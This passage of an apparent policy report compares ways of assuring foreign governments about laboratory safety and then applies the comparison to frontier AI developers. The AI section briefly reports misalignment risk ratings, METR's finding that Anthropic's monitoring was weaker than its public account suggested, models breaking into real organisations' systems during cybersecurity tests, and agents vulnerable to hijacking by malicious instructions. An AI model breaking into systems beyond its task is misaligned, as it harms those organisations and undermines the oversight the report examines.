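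The two governments, though, largely settled the matter between themselves in seven months. South Korea depended on American troops for its defence and did not want to prove that its ally was making weapons. The United States needed South Korea's consent to keep its troops there. Both governments therefore wanted an answer they could defend in public.

North Korea drew the opposite conclusion from the same accident, and in June 2015 it asked the UN Security Council to investigate what it called American preparations for biological war. The joint inquiry did not satisfy North Korea, and was not designed to.

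### Georgia invites the treaty's members

In the last of these disputes, the accuser, Russia, was a rival from the start. It had questioned for years why the US Defense Department supported laboratories in former Soviet states, especially the Richard Lugar Center in Tbilisi, Georgia. Russia had fought a war with Georgia in 2008. The United States had helped to build the centre, which opened in 2013 and had the region's first BSL-3 laboratory. Georgia now owned and ran it, but a small US Army research unit rented space there.

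In July 2018 Georgia invited every member of the BWC to visit the centre. The accusations escalated while it was arranging the visit. In October a Russian general suggested that the centre might have tested a toxic or biological agent on Georgians under cover of a hepatitis treatment programme, and said that 73 people had died. Georgia denied the accusation.

UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024) lists earlier visits of this kind to a German military research institute in 2016 and to five Moroccan institutions in 2017. But no earlier host was responding to a public accusation from another treaty member.

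The visit took place on 14 and 15 November 2018. Nineteen experts and diplomats came from 17 countries, including Cameroon, Chile, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Three observers joined them from the European Union's diplomatic service, the BWC's support unit and King's College London. Germany paid travel costs for those who needed help. Russia was invited but did not take part, though at least one Russian television channel filmed the opening.

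Georgia and Germany published the visitors' findings in *Building Confidence through Transparency* (United Nations, 2018), a paper for the treaty's members. The observer from King's College wrote a longer and more candid account, *Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia* (Lentzos, 2018).

The visitors toured all the BSL-2 laboratories, the American unit's rooms, the ventilation plant, the stores and the roof. On the first day they watched three people at work in the BSL-3 laboratory through its windows, which WHO's smallpox inspectors do not get to do at the CDC. Four experts with BSL-3 experience later went inside and spent three hours discussing the laboratory's projects, safety systems and pathogen inventory. Visitors could also question staff and ask for documents, and they received training and maintenance records, emergency procedures and minutes of the biosafety committee.

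The hosts also volunteered that part of the space intended for BSL-3 work had failed certification, and that the centre was using it for less dangerous work. The American unit told the visitors that it did no classified research and gave them descriptions of its projects, on subjects such as respiratory infections, antibiotic resistance and mosquitoes.

The visitors checked the floor area, staff, types of pathogen and other details against Georgia's yearly declaration under the treaty and found them consistent. They reported that they had "observed nothing that was inconsistent with prophylactic, protective and other peaceful purposes". A Malaysian defence official led the drafting, and the hosts stayed out of the room.

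### What the visit could not prove

The visitors drew a careful conclusion and had good evidence for it. They didn't say that Georgia had never broken the treaty, which nobody could establish in a two-day visit arranged months ahead. They also didn't settle the accusation about the hepatitis patients. Neither account mentions anyone checking medical records, and looking at freezers in November would not show how patients had died earlier.

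They were less careful in their claims about safety, writing that the centre's biosafety measures met "international standards" though their task was to look for signs of weapons work. Neither account mentions incident reports, which WHO's inspectors read at the CDC. The visit also gave some assurance of the centre's competence, since training and maintenance records are useful evidence, but a government worried mainly about accidents would want a longer inspection by biosafety specialists.

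The choice of visitors was another weakness. The team included an American, although the United States was both a tenant of the centre and the main target of the accusations. Several of the other countries taking part were American allies. But Iraq, Malaysia and Mali also put their names to the paper reporting the results, and Kazakhstan, a Russian ally, took part in the visit. Kazakhstan had a reason to want such visits to succeed, since it also had a laboratory built with American help.

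Georgia's wish to win the public argument also hindered the visit. Lentzos describes visitors stepping off their bus in front of more than a dozen journalists. Georgia's deputy foreign minister called the visit a "tool to counter false media propaganda", and many government experts felt unable to ask questions while cameras were running. They had no real disagreements about the findings, but took nearly three hours to finish an 11-paragraph report because they knew how governments would use it.

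When Georgia presented the results in Geneva that December, Russia and China were among the countries that commented. The discussion included the lack of a robust method, which could lead to politically motivated conclusions, and whether visitors should take samples for analysis.

Lentzos thought the visit was, if anything, too formal. Georgia had allowed written questions, formal interviews and requests for map coordinates, and she worried that these made a friendly visit look like an inspection. This concern is reasonable if the aim is to encourage other countries to host visits. But Georgia was also trying to answer an accusation, and more formal methods would have helped with that. Russia would have had fewer objections if a neutral body had chosen the visitors and they had had the right to take samples. It probably would still have had some, and it continued to accuse the centre after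 the visit.

### The accusations against Ukraine

Russia made similar claims about Ukraine on a much larger scale after invading it in February 2022. The US Defense Department had spent about $200 million since 2005 on 46 Ukrainian laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites, mainly to improve safety and disease detection. In March 2022 the Russian defence ministry published documents that it said were evidence of a weapons programme. Some recorded that Ukrainian laboratories had destroyed pathogens on the day of the invasion.

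WHO gave a simpler explanation for the destruction of pathogens, saying it had advised Ukraine to destroy its most dangerous ones so that they would not escape if fighting damaged a laboratory. The advice was sensible, but following it also destroyed material that an inspector might have wanted to see, so one government could see responsible biosafety where another saw a cover-up.

Russia took its claims to the Security Council on 11 March. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told members that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. She added that it had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate, and pointed them to the procedures in the BWC.

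The treaty has two such procedures, and Russia used both. Under Article V, members agree to consult each other about problems. Russia called a formal consultative meeting, held in Geneva in August and September 2022. The only earlier one was in 1997, after Cuba accused the United States of spreading an insect pest from an aircraft. Russia submitted its questions and documents, and the United States and Ukraine answered in detail. Most delegations that took a position accepted the answers, while a few of Russia's partners supported Russia. The meeting worked by consensus, so its final report could only record that members had not agreed.

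Article VI allows a member to lodge a complaint with the Security Council, which may then investigate. Russia lodged the first such complaint in October 2022 and proposed a commission of all 15 Council members, which would have had to report by the end of November. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

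The three Western governments didn't need to use their vetoes, because the resolution to set up the commission received only two of the nine votes it required. The abstentions are harder to interpret, because countries such as India, Brazil and Kenya had often tried to avoid taking sides over the war. They may have doubted Russia's evidence, disliked the proposed commission or wanted to stay out of the argument. At the least, Russia had failed to persuade them that its evidence justified an investigation on its terms.

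The United States and Ukraine relied mostly on documents and explanations, since a visit like Georgia's would have been very difficult in a country under attack. Ukraine's years of declarations, published research and joint projects with foreign scientists helped, because other governments could compare Russia's claims with a record made before anyone needed it to rebut them.

None of this persuaded Russia, which kept repeating the accusations after the vote. It was using them to help justify a war and had little to gain from accepting an answer. A government in Georgia's or Ukraine's position should not judge its openness by whether the accuser gives up, because openness can still persuade third parties. Their support can determine whether an accusation leads to more than further accusations.

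## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Ukraine could answer Russia's accusations partly with records that existed before the invasion. Most governments in the other disputes had few such records to show. In the table, "foreign access before" means visits or work by foreign experts before the accident or accusation.

| Case | Agreed safety standard | Foreign access before | Agreed way to investigate | Reciprocity | Time to find the cause | Outcome |
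|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox laboratories | WHO's inspection protocol | About every two years | No right to extra visits after an accident | Same rules for both | – | Inspections continue |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | None | None | Complaint to the Security Council, never used | None | 13 to 15 years | Scientists traced the leak |
| Visits in Russia, the US and the UK, 1991–94 | None | None before 1991 | Negotiated as they went | Yes, with constant disputes | – | Visits stopped |
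| SARS in Singapore, 2003 | Voluntary guidance | None known | None; Singapore appointed a panel | Not an issue | Two weeks | New law |
| SARS in Beijing, 2004 | Voluntary guidance | None known | None; China invited WHO | Not an issue | Ten weeks | Five officials lost their posts |
| Anthrax at Osan, 2015 | None for killing spores | None known | Joint US–Korean committee | Not an issue | Two months | New rule on notice |
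| Lugar Center, Georgia, 2018 | None | US Army unit on site | None; Georgia designed the visit | None | – | Visitors satisfied, Russia not |
| Ukraine, 2022 | None | Joint projects | Two BWC procedures | None | – | No agreement |
| COVID-19 and the WIV | General ISO standards, in the French agreement | French experts, mostly before it opened; American tours | None | China demanded it, neither side offered it | Still unknown | Funding bans and lasting distrust |

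Singapore, China in 2004 and the United States in 2015 all explained their accidents within months, apparently without any earlier foreign inspections. So a government that wants an answer can explain a small accident without such inspections. Rivals have done much worse, and only the smallpox inspections have lasted between them. Those inspections are also the only ones that combine common requirements, regular access and equal treatment. But they are a single case, and both governments also wanted other countries' permission to keep the virus, so it is hard to tell how much each feature mattered.

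An agreed procedure isn't enough either. The joint committee worked for Osan because both governments wanted to settle the matter, but the BWC's two procedures failed over Ukraine because Russia didn't want to settle it.

Reciprocity has helped with smallpox, where the United States and Russia each have one site and WHO inspects both. In the early 1990s, Western and Russian teams inspected each other's sites, and Russia had many more suspect sites. Reciprocity is probably much easier with a neutral inspector and similar numbers of sites.

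Rival governments have accepted more foreign scrutiny in nuclear power and aviation, where accidents also harm people in other countries.

### Nuclear safety after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Governments responded with a treaty, the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each member must license and inspect its plants, keep its regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear power, and make sure plants have enough qualified staff. A country that can't bring an old plant up to standard should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible.

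Members submit reports on how they meet these duties and question one another about the reports at review meetings, which must take place at least every three years. The debates are confidential, but members publish a summary they have all agreed on. If two members disagree about how to apply the treaty, they must consult each other at a meeting. The treaty does not provide for international inspections or penalties.

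GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993) reports interviews with representatives of 24 countries during negotiations over a nuclear safety treaty. Twenty-one opposed both binding technical standards and international enforcement, mainly because they saw reactor safety as a national responsibility. The other three, which had no nuclear power plants but were next to countries that did, wanted both. American officials argued that the countries with the most dangerous reactors, in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, would not sign a treaty they couldn't comply with. They also feared that countries would agree only on weak standards. Two of the three neighbours answered that Western plants already exceeded the proposed standards, and that the point was to bring the worst reactors up to them.

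The American argument was probably right about who would sign, and the treaty had 98 members at its latest review meeting, in April 2026. According to the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), 87 attended. All but 13 members filed a report, and none of the 13 has a nuclear power plant. Before the meeting, members sent one another 5,481 written questions, and only 79 went unanswered. Officials evidently read the reports, whereas many of their counterparts under the BWC do not read the yearly declarations.

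The weaknesses are more obvious when a member needs something other than advice. Ukraine told the April meeting that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of the Zaporizhzhia plant in an armed conflict. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) blamed Russia's presence there. Other members disputed how the plant was reported on, and the treaty gave the meeting no power to act. The members also found that the seven groups reviewing the reports had judged countries differently, despite a common checklist. Only 12 of the national reports were on the public website at the time.

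#### Visits to the plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets nuclear safety standards and sends teams to review operational safety at nuclear power plants. It set up the review programme in 1982, after the Three Mile Island accident in the United States, and sent the first team to a South Korean plant in August 1983. By May 2022 it had carried out 213 missions in 37 countries. IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)* describes how the missions work.

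A government asks for a mission 18 to 24 months in advance and agrees its scope with the IAEA. The plant assesses itself and sends the team documents. A typical team of two or three IAEA staff and 10 to 13 outside experts then spends three weeks at the site. The experts read records and interview staff, but usually spend more than half of the review watching people work. They compare what they see with the IAEA's safety standards and discuss their findings with the plant every day. About 18 months later a smaller team returns to check what the plant has fixed.

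This is much better evidence of competence than a foreign government gets about most laboratories. WHO's smallpox inspectors, for example, see the CDC's laboratory only when it is shut. In 93 follow-up visits between 2001 and 2018, inspectors found that the plants had resolved or made satisfactory progress on over 97% of the findings. Plants that invite inspectors are probably keener than most to fix their faults, though, so a compulsory scheme might not do as well.

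The missions are voluntary, and countries use them very unevenly. By 2022 France had hosted 34, the United States nine and India one. Two years after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the IAEA's head said that requests did not seem to have increased and that several countries had never made one (Dalton (2013), in *IAEA Head Calls On Nuclear Plants To Ask For Osart Missions*). The IAEA later wrote that Fukushima had led countries to request missions more often, so the increase may have come after 2013. The agency releases a mission's report after 90 days unless the host country objects, so a worried neighbour may never see it.

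#### Reviews by other operators

Power companies, until then divided along Cold War lines, set up their own system in 1989, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). WANO's *Our history* explains the change by saying Chernobyl showed that "an event at one plant impacted every plant". A company with an excellent safety record could still lose public support, or its licence, because of another operator's accident.

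The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) now sends experts from other companies to review each member's nuclear plants every four years, with a follow-up visit two years later. It has completed more than 1,000 reviews, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. Each quarter, it collects about 60 indicators from every member's plants, such as whether the maintenance backlog is growing. After a review, WANO gives the company's chief executive a number that ranks the company's performance against the rest of the industry (Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*).

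WANO works in strict confidence. This probably makes operators franker with their reviewers, but it also means the reviews can't reassure a foreign government. WANO may well prevent more accidents than the treaty does, though outsiders mostly have to rely on its own account.

### Aviation audits and the American ratings

Governments have more leverage in aviation, because an airline needs a country's permission to fly there. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards under a treaty called the Chicago Convention. At ICAO's 1992 assembly, members raised concerns that some governments seemed unable to supervise their own airlines. A later assembly told ICAO to audit every member regularly, according to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*, and the audits began in January 1999. By the start of 2025, these audits or related checks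 had covered 187 countries, 97% of the membership (ICAO, 2025).

ICAO audits governments rather than airlines. It looks at eight "critical elements" of supervision, which include laws, trained inspectors, licensing, surveillance and whether the regulator gets safety problems fixed. At first the public couldn't read the results. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) reports that the first extracts came out in 2006 and that publishing audit summaries would become compulsory in March 2008.

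The United States penalizes failure to meet the same standards. After a foreign airline's accident in New York in 1990, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, began to assess its foreign counterparts. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* sets out the steps. When an airline applies to fly to the United States, or to sell seats under an American airline's flight code, the FAA normally sends a small team, including aviation safety inspectors and a lawyer, to the airline's home country for a week. The team works through a published checklist based on the eight elements. The foreign regulator can then correct any faults before the FAA rates its country.

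Category 1 means the country meets ICAO's standards. A country that fails on even one element gets Category 2, and its airlines may keep their existing American flights but not add any. Since 2022 the FAA has also frozen services at their current level as soon as it notifies a country of a safety concern that calls for a reassessment.

Mexico shows how strong this incentive is. In October 2026 it still had its Category 1 rating, but an American audit had found 21 faults. Mexico had until December to fix them or its airlines could lose the right to add flights to the United States, according to The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026). A final ruling is due in February 2027 (El Imparcial, *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea*, 2026). Mexico has given its regulator more money and 100 extra staff to avoid a downgrade, airliners.de reports in *FAA-Herabstufung*.

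Countries accept the ratings because their airlines want American passengers. The United States also didn't need a new treaty, because the Chicago Convention already required permission for scheduled flights and US air agreements let either side restrict an unsafe airline. A small country has the same legal rights, but it would struggle to make a large one change its regulator.

The ratings also don't show whether a particular airline is safe, and they cover only countries whose airlines have or want business with the United States. The FAA's policy statement in the Federal Register (2022) says that a rating is unreliable after two years unless the two regulators stay in close contact. The same statement reports that two-thirds of the regulators in the first assessments had deficiencies, while 90% of rated countries were in Category 1 by 2022. The FAA treats this as evidence that the programme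 works. It probably does, but the FAA also removes inactive countries from the list, so the two figures don't describe the same group.

No laboratory needs a foreign government's permission to operate, but some need foreign money, partners or virus samples. The American order of May 2025 uses this dependence by stopping funding for dangerous research in countries with weak oversight. Unlike the FAA's system, it has no published checklist, no visit and no way for a country to regain a good rating.

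### What a refusal tells outsiders

Routine inspections also make it easier to interpret a government's behaviour after an accident. An example with invented numbers shows why, though the numbers are not estimates for COVID-19 or any other outbreak.

Suppose the odds that a laboratory accident caused an outbreak are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A government whose laboratory caused it refuses access to inspectors 95% of the time. Inspections are rare and governments see them as accusations, so innocent governments refuse 80% of the time. To update the odds after a refusal, multiply them by the ratio of the two refusal rates:

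1/4 × 0.95/0.80 ≈ 0.30

Odds of 0.30 to 1 are a probability of about 23%, so the refusal has told outsiders almost nothing. Now suppose that inspections are routine and innocent governments refuse only 10% of the time:

1/4 × 0.95/0.10 ≈ 2.4

The same refusal now raises the probability to about 70%. If the government lets the inspectors in, the calculation uses the acceptance rates instead, 5% and 90%, and the probability falls to about 1%.

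| Innocent governments refuse | Probability of an accident after a refusal | Probability after access |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 23% | 6% |
| 10% of the time | 70% | 1% |

Openness is fairly reassuring even in the top row, but outsiders would seldom see it because governments there refuse 83% of all requests. China's refusal of laboratory audits in 2021 was closer to the top row, because no government routinely accepted such audits and China had reasons to object whether or not there had been an accident.

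The example overstates how reassuring access is, because a guilty government might let inspectors in if it thinks it has hidden the evidence. If it refused only 30% of the time, the probability of guilt after access would be 16% in the bottom row instead of 1%. The assessment would then depend mainly on what the inspectors found, and they would find more if they had records from earlier visits for comparison.

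### Would earlier inspections have prevented the COVID-19 conflict?

Suppose an international team had inspected the WIV every two years from 2017, as WHO is supposed to inspect the smallpox laboratories, and had published its findings.

There is a fairly strong case that inspections before the outbreak would have helped. The inspectors would have known whether the shortage of trained staff in early 2018 had ended. They would have had copies of some inventories, training records and incident reports from before the outbreak, which nobody could have accused China of altering afterwards. They might also have had a standing right to return. After the World Health Assembly requested a study in 2020, eight months passed before the joint team started work. If China had turned away inspectors it had admitted before, other governments could have drawn a firmer conclusion.

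But the team might never have inspected the BSL-2 and BSL-3 rooms where the WIV studied coronaviruses, because most proposals concentrate on BSL-4 laboratories.

Even a broader inspection would have left many questions unanswered. An inventory can't rule out a sample that nobody listed, as the forgotten smallpox vials in Maryland showed. If the virus came from an animal, the best evidence was at markets and farms, which laboratory inspectors don't visit. The inspectors would also have found some faults, as they nearly always do, and American politicians would probably have used these against China much as China used the CDC's findings at Fort Detrick. The two governments had other reasons to blame each other too.

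Earlier inspections would therefore probably not have prevented the conflict. If they had covered the BSL-2 and BSL-3 rooms, they could have made the laboratory a smaller part of the conflict, and China would have found it easier to agree to a proper audit early on. They might also have led the WIV to move some of its work to BSL-3.

### A register of laboratories

*A Guide to Getting Serious About Bio-Lab Safety*, by Richard Pilch and Miles Pomper (War on the Rocks, 2020), proposed that WHO's members amend the International Health Regulations to require every BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratory to register. The requirement would also cover BSL-2 laboratories that work on contagious agents that are fairly lethal or have no treatment or vaccine. Governments would list the agents and activities at each level. WHO would publish totals and trends but keep the details on a restricted website to avoid helping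 thieves.

This would fill the largest gap in the BWC's Form A, which leaves out most BSL-3 laboratories. It might still miss some of the work that matters most, because a laboratory could argue that a newly found bat virus isn't known to harm people and so doesn't need to be declared.

Registration would add to some governments' administrative burden because they would first have to find out which high-containment laboratories they have. Pilch and Pomper say it would add no burden because governments already collect the information, but they also say that nobody has a full list of these laboratories, even in the United States. The Federal Select Agent Program knew of 1,495 BSL-3 laboratories there in 2010, but only because they belonged to organisations that held listed agents. Governments' lack of this information is a good reason to introduce registration.

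RAND suggests that if WHO's members won't act, existing threat-reduction programmes, which help other countries secure dangerous materials, could count the laboratories instead. The American programme has the contacts to do this, and its list would be useful to the United States. But Russia has spent years accusing the laboratories the programme supports of weapons work, so it could easily dismiss the list.

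### An international auditor

Garbuglia and colleagues want an independent body "similar in concept" to the IAEA, with engineers, virologists and security experts who could assess buildings, work practices and maintenance budgets. The comparison is a little misleading because the IAEA's compulsory inspections check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, while its operational safety teams go only where a government invites them. A laboratory auditor with a right of entry would therefore have more power over safety than the IAEA has.

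Inspecting every high-containment laboratory would also take an enormous staff. *Glaring Gaps in Governance for High-Risk Life Science Laboratories*, an article in Stanford's student policy review, suggests that countries with experience of BSL-4 laboratories appoint national agencies to inspect them every year and report to WHO or the BWC. International inspectors could then concentrate on countries with less experience. But a foreign rival has little reason to trust a national agency's report, and the agency may not hear about every accident. The article describes a 2019 safety breach at the University of Wisconsin–Madison during work on a laboratory-made bird flu virus. The university decided for itself that nobody could have been exposed and did not tell public health officials.

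ICAO's method would deal with part of this problem. An international team could audit each country's laboratory regulator, including whether it inspects without warning and makes laboratories fix faults. BSL-3 laboratories exist in 149 countries, by the highest published count. ICAO completed about 40 audits a year in the cycle that ended in 2010, and at that rate a team could visit all 149 countries in less than four years. The team would have to assess very different systems. Canada renews laboratory licences every year and Australia every three years, while Germany and England grant them permanently, according to Garbuglia and colleagues.

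Such an audit would show whether a government can supervise its laboratories, but not whether a particular laboratory is safe. The team could also visit the few dozen BSL-4 laboratories, and perhaps BSL-3 laboratories that experiment with potential pandemic viruses, the way WHO visits the smallpox laboratories.

### Peer review

Pilch and Pomper also propose an international board of scientists, modelled on WANO. Laboratories would submit their riskiest projects, such as experiments to make a virus more transmissible, and the board would approve them, return them for changes or reject them. It would then inspect the approved work, sometimes without notice. The board would have far more power than WANO, because nuclear operators accept frank criticism from colleagues but haven't given them a veto over what they build. Many governments would refuse to let a foreign board stop their research,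 especially in biodefence.

A programme closer to the real WANO would be easier to start. Staff from one BSL-4 laboratory would spend a week or two watching work at another and give its director a confidential report. Voluntary networks of these laboratories already exist and could organise the visits. Laboratories have some of the same motives as nuclear operators, because they could all lose public support and funding after one serious accident. The dispute over the WIV has already led to new restrictions on research.

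Confidential reviews would probably make laboratories safer, but a worried government would learn very little from them. The review programme could at least publish which laboratories had taken part, when reviewers last visited each one and whether it had fixed its most serious faults. Laboratories that had never allowed a peer review would then be easy to identify.

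## What a foreign government can learn today about an AI developer's safety

Frontier AI developers, the companies and institutes that build the most capable general-purpose models, have already borrowed from high-containment laboratories. In September 2023 the American company Anthropic published a safety policy that sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels (BSLs). A foreign government that hears a laboratory is BSL-4 has a rough idea of its walls, suits and air filters, but it learns much less about a developer's safeguards from a model's ASL.

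### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

ASL-1 covered models that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but offered little that a search engine didn't. ASL-3 covered models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left defining the higher levels for later. Each level required safeguards, mainly against theft of the model and misuse by customers. Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

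The company kept the principle that safeguards should get stricter as the hazard grows. Laboratories rate the hazard by risk group and the safeguards by biosafety level, but the company at first used one number for both. It separated the two in 2024, and "ASL" came to mean only the safeguards.

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, but AI had no shared standard or licensing authority to back them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use their own scales, and no regulator checks that a company meets the requirements of its level. Anthropic can also change its own rules. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Revising the rules may well be sensible, since nobody understood these risks well in 2023. But it makes an ASL more like "BSL-3+", where each laboratory chooses its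 own extra precautions, than like BSL-3.

### What outsiders can see

| Evidence | Who assesses | Access | What a rival government could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policies and risk reports | The developer | Full, but the developer decides what to publish | What the developer promised, not whether it kept the promise |
| Outside evaluators' reviews | Mostly non-profits | Whatever the developer agrees to | The published reasoning |
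| Tests by government institutes | British or American officials | The model, usually by voluntary agreement | Only what the institute publishes |
| Duties under EU law | The developer, then the European Commission | Documents and, on demand, the model | Very little, because the files are confidential |
| Chinese registration | The developer, then the Chinese internet regulator | The developer's safety assessment | That a service has registered |
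| Downloadable models | Anyone | The model itself | How that model behaves, and some of how it works inside |

Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Outsiders know about the gap only because Anthropic told them. A competitor that never looked for such gaps would seem safer, just as a country that doesn't count laboratory releases can look better than one that does.

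#### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, needs the companies' permission to test leading American models before release. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give it a new model, Mythos 5.1. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. One official said this was "because they're American companies".

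The UK got its access back in October. When asked whether the arrangement would last, the British AI minister said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). If a close ally with probably the best testing team of any government can lose access for weeks, a rival can hardly expect to get any.

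American officials run their own checks under rules that outsiders can't see. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and that groups on both the left and the right had asked for it.

#### European and Chinese rules

EU law comes closest to having all five parts of competence assurance across a border. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. American companies accept this because they want European customers, and Mexico accepts American aviation audits for much the same reason.

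The enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. The duties apply to models that a developer puts on the EU market, so a company could use a more capable model internally for months and European officials would have much weaker grounds for asking about it. The Chinese and US governments have no right to see what the Commission collects.

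In China, a company must submit a safety assessment to the internet regulator before it offers a chatbot to the public. The assessments focus on what the chatbot says, including political content. The public can see which services have registered, but not their assessments. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, also discusses loss of human control, but it is only guidance. The nearest Chinese equivalent to Anthropic's policy is probably the framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. An American official can read this framework, but can't tell from it whether any Chinese company follows it.

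### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has published the most in-depth look inside a frontier developer. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, and it also published reviews of two sections of the company's August risk report.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, gives METR's first set of conclusions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards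 or training. They judged the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The work inside Anthropic went much further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Faster progress leaves less time to notice and fix safety problems. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its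 models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work before METR had reached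 a conclusion.

The public version of the risk report was also more reassuring than the private one. It described Anthropic's research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was accurate, but a reader would reasonably have imagined a smaller number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

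Outside scrutiny also helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The next month, while assembling records for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had left out, and it contained a fourth incident (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). The company then scanned 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Staff found the fourth incident because they had to prepare evidence for an outsider, much as filling in the BWC's forms makes governments check what they know.

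### What Beijing and Washington could conclude

A Chinese official who read all this could conclude that an American evaluator with unusual access considered the risk low in July, for reasons that may not last. METR based its reassurance mainly on the models' limited abilities, and two weeks later it reported that those abilities were growing at twice the earlier rate. Together, the two documents should reassure Beijing less than the October review alone.

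The official could not check much of it. METR relied on Anthropic for access, and it acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work, which is more than WHO did about Peter Daszak. A suspicious government might still see METR and Anthropic as parts of one small American community. It would probably believe METR's criticisms more readily than its reassurances, and could quote them as China quoted the CDC's findings at Fort Detrick.

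The redactions are an even harder problem because Anthropic withheld evidence that could help other developers, and Chinese developers are among the competitors it would least want to help. The details that would let Beijing judge how fast Anthropic is moving would also help Chinese companies catch up. American drug companies made a similar objection to biological inspections, but a laboratory can usually show its filter tests without revealing how to make its product. An AI developer can likewise show some safety evidence, such as incident records and access controls, without helping its competitors, but it mostly can't do this with evidence about the pace of its research.

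The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants the US Congress to subpoena the full METR report, which Beijing cannot do.

The US government knows more about Chinese AI models than about the companies that make them. Chinese developers have released many of their models for anyone to download, so American officials can test them without permission, retrain them and examine their internal workings. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that, in its tests, software agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions than agents built on American models. China can't do the same with Anthropic's models, because Anthropic doesn't sell them in China or release them for download.

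A downloaded model, like a sample from a laboratory's freezer, shows what was made there, but not whether anyone stole a copy, what the staff are working on now or what went wrong last month. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside four American developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The US government has no comparable report on a Chinese developer, so it would have to rely on published papers, former employees and its intelligence agencies, as it did over Wuhan.

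### Levels of assurance for an audit

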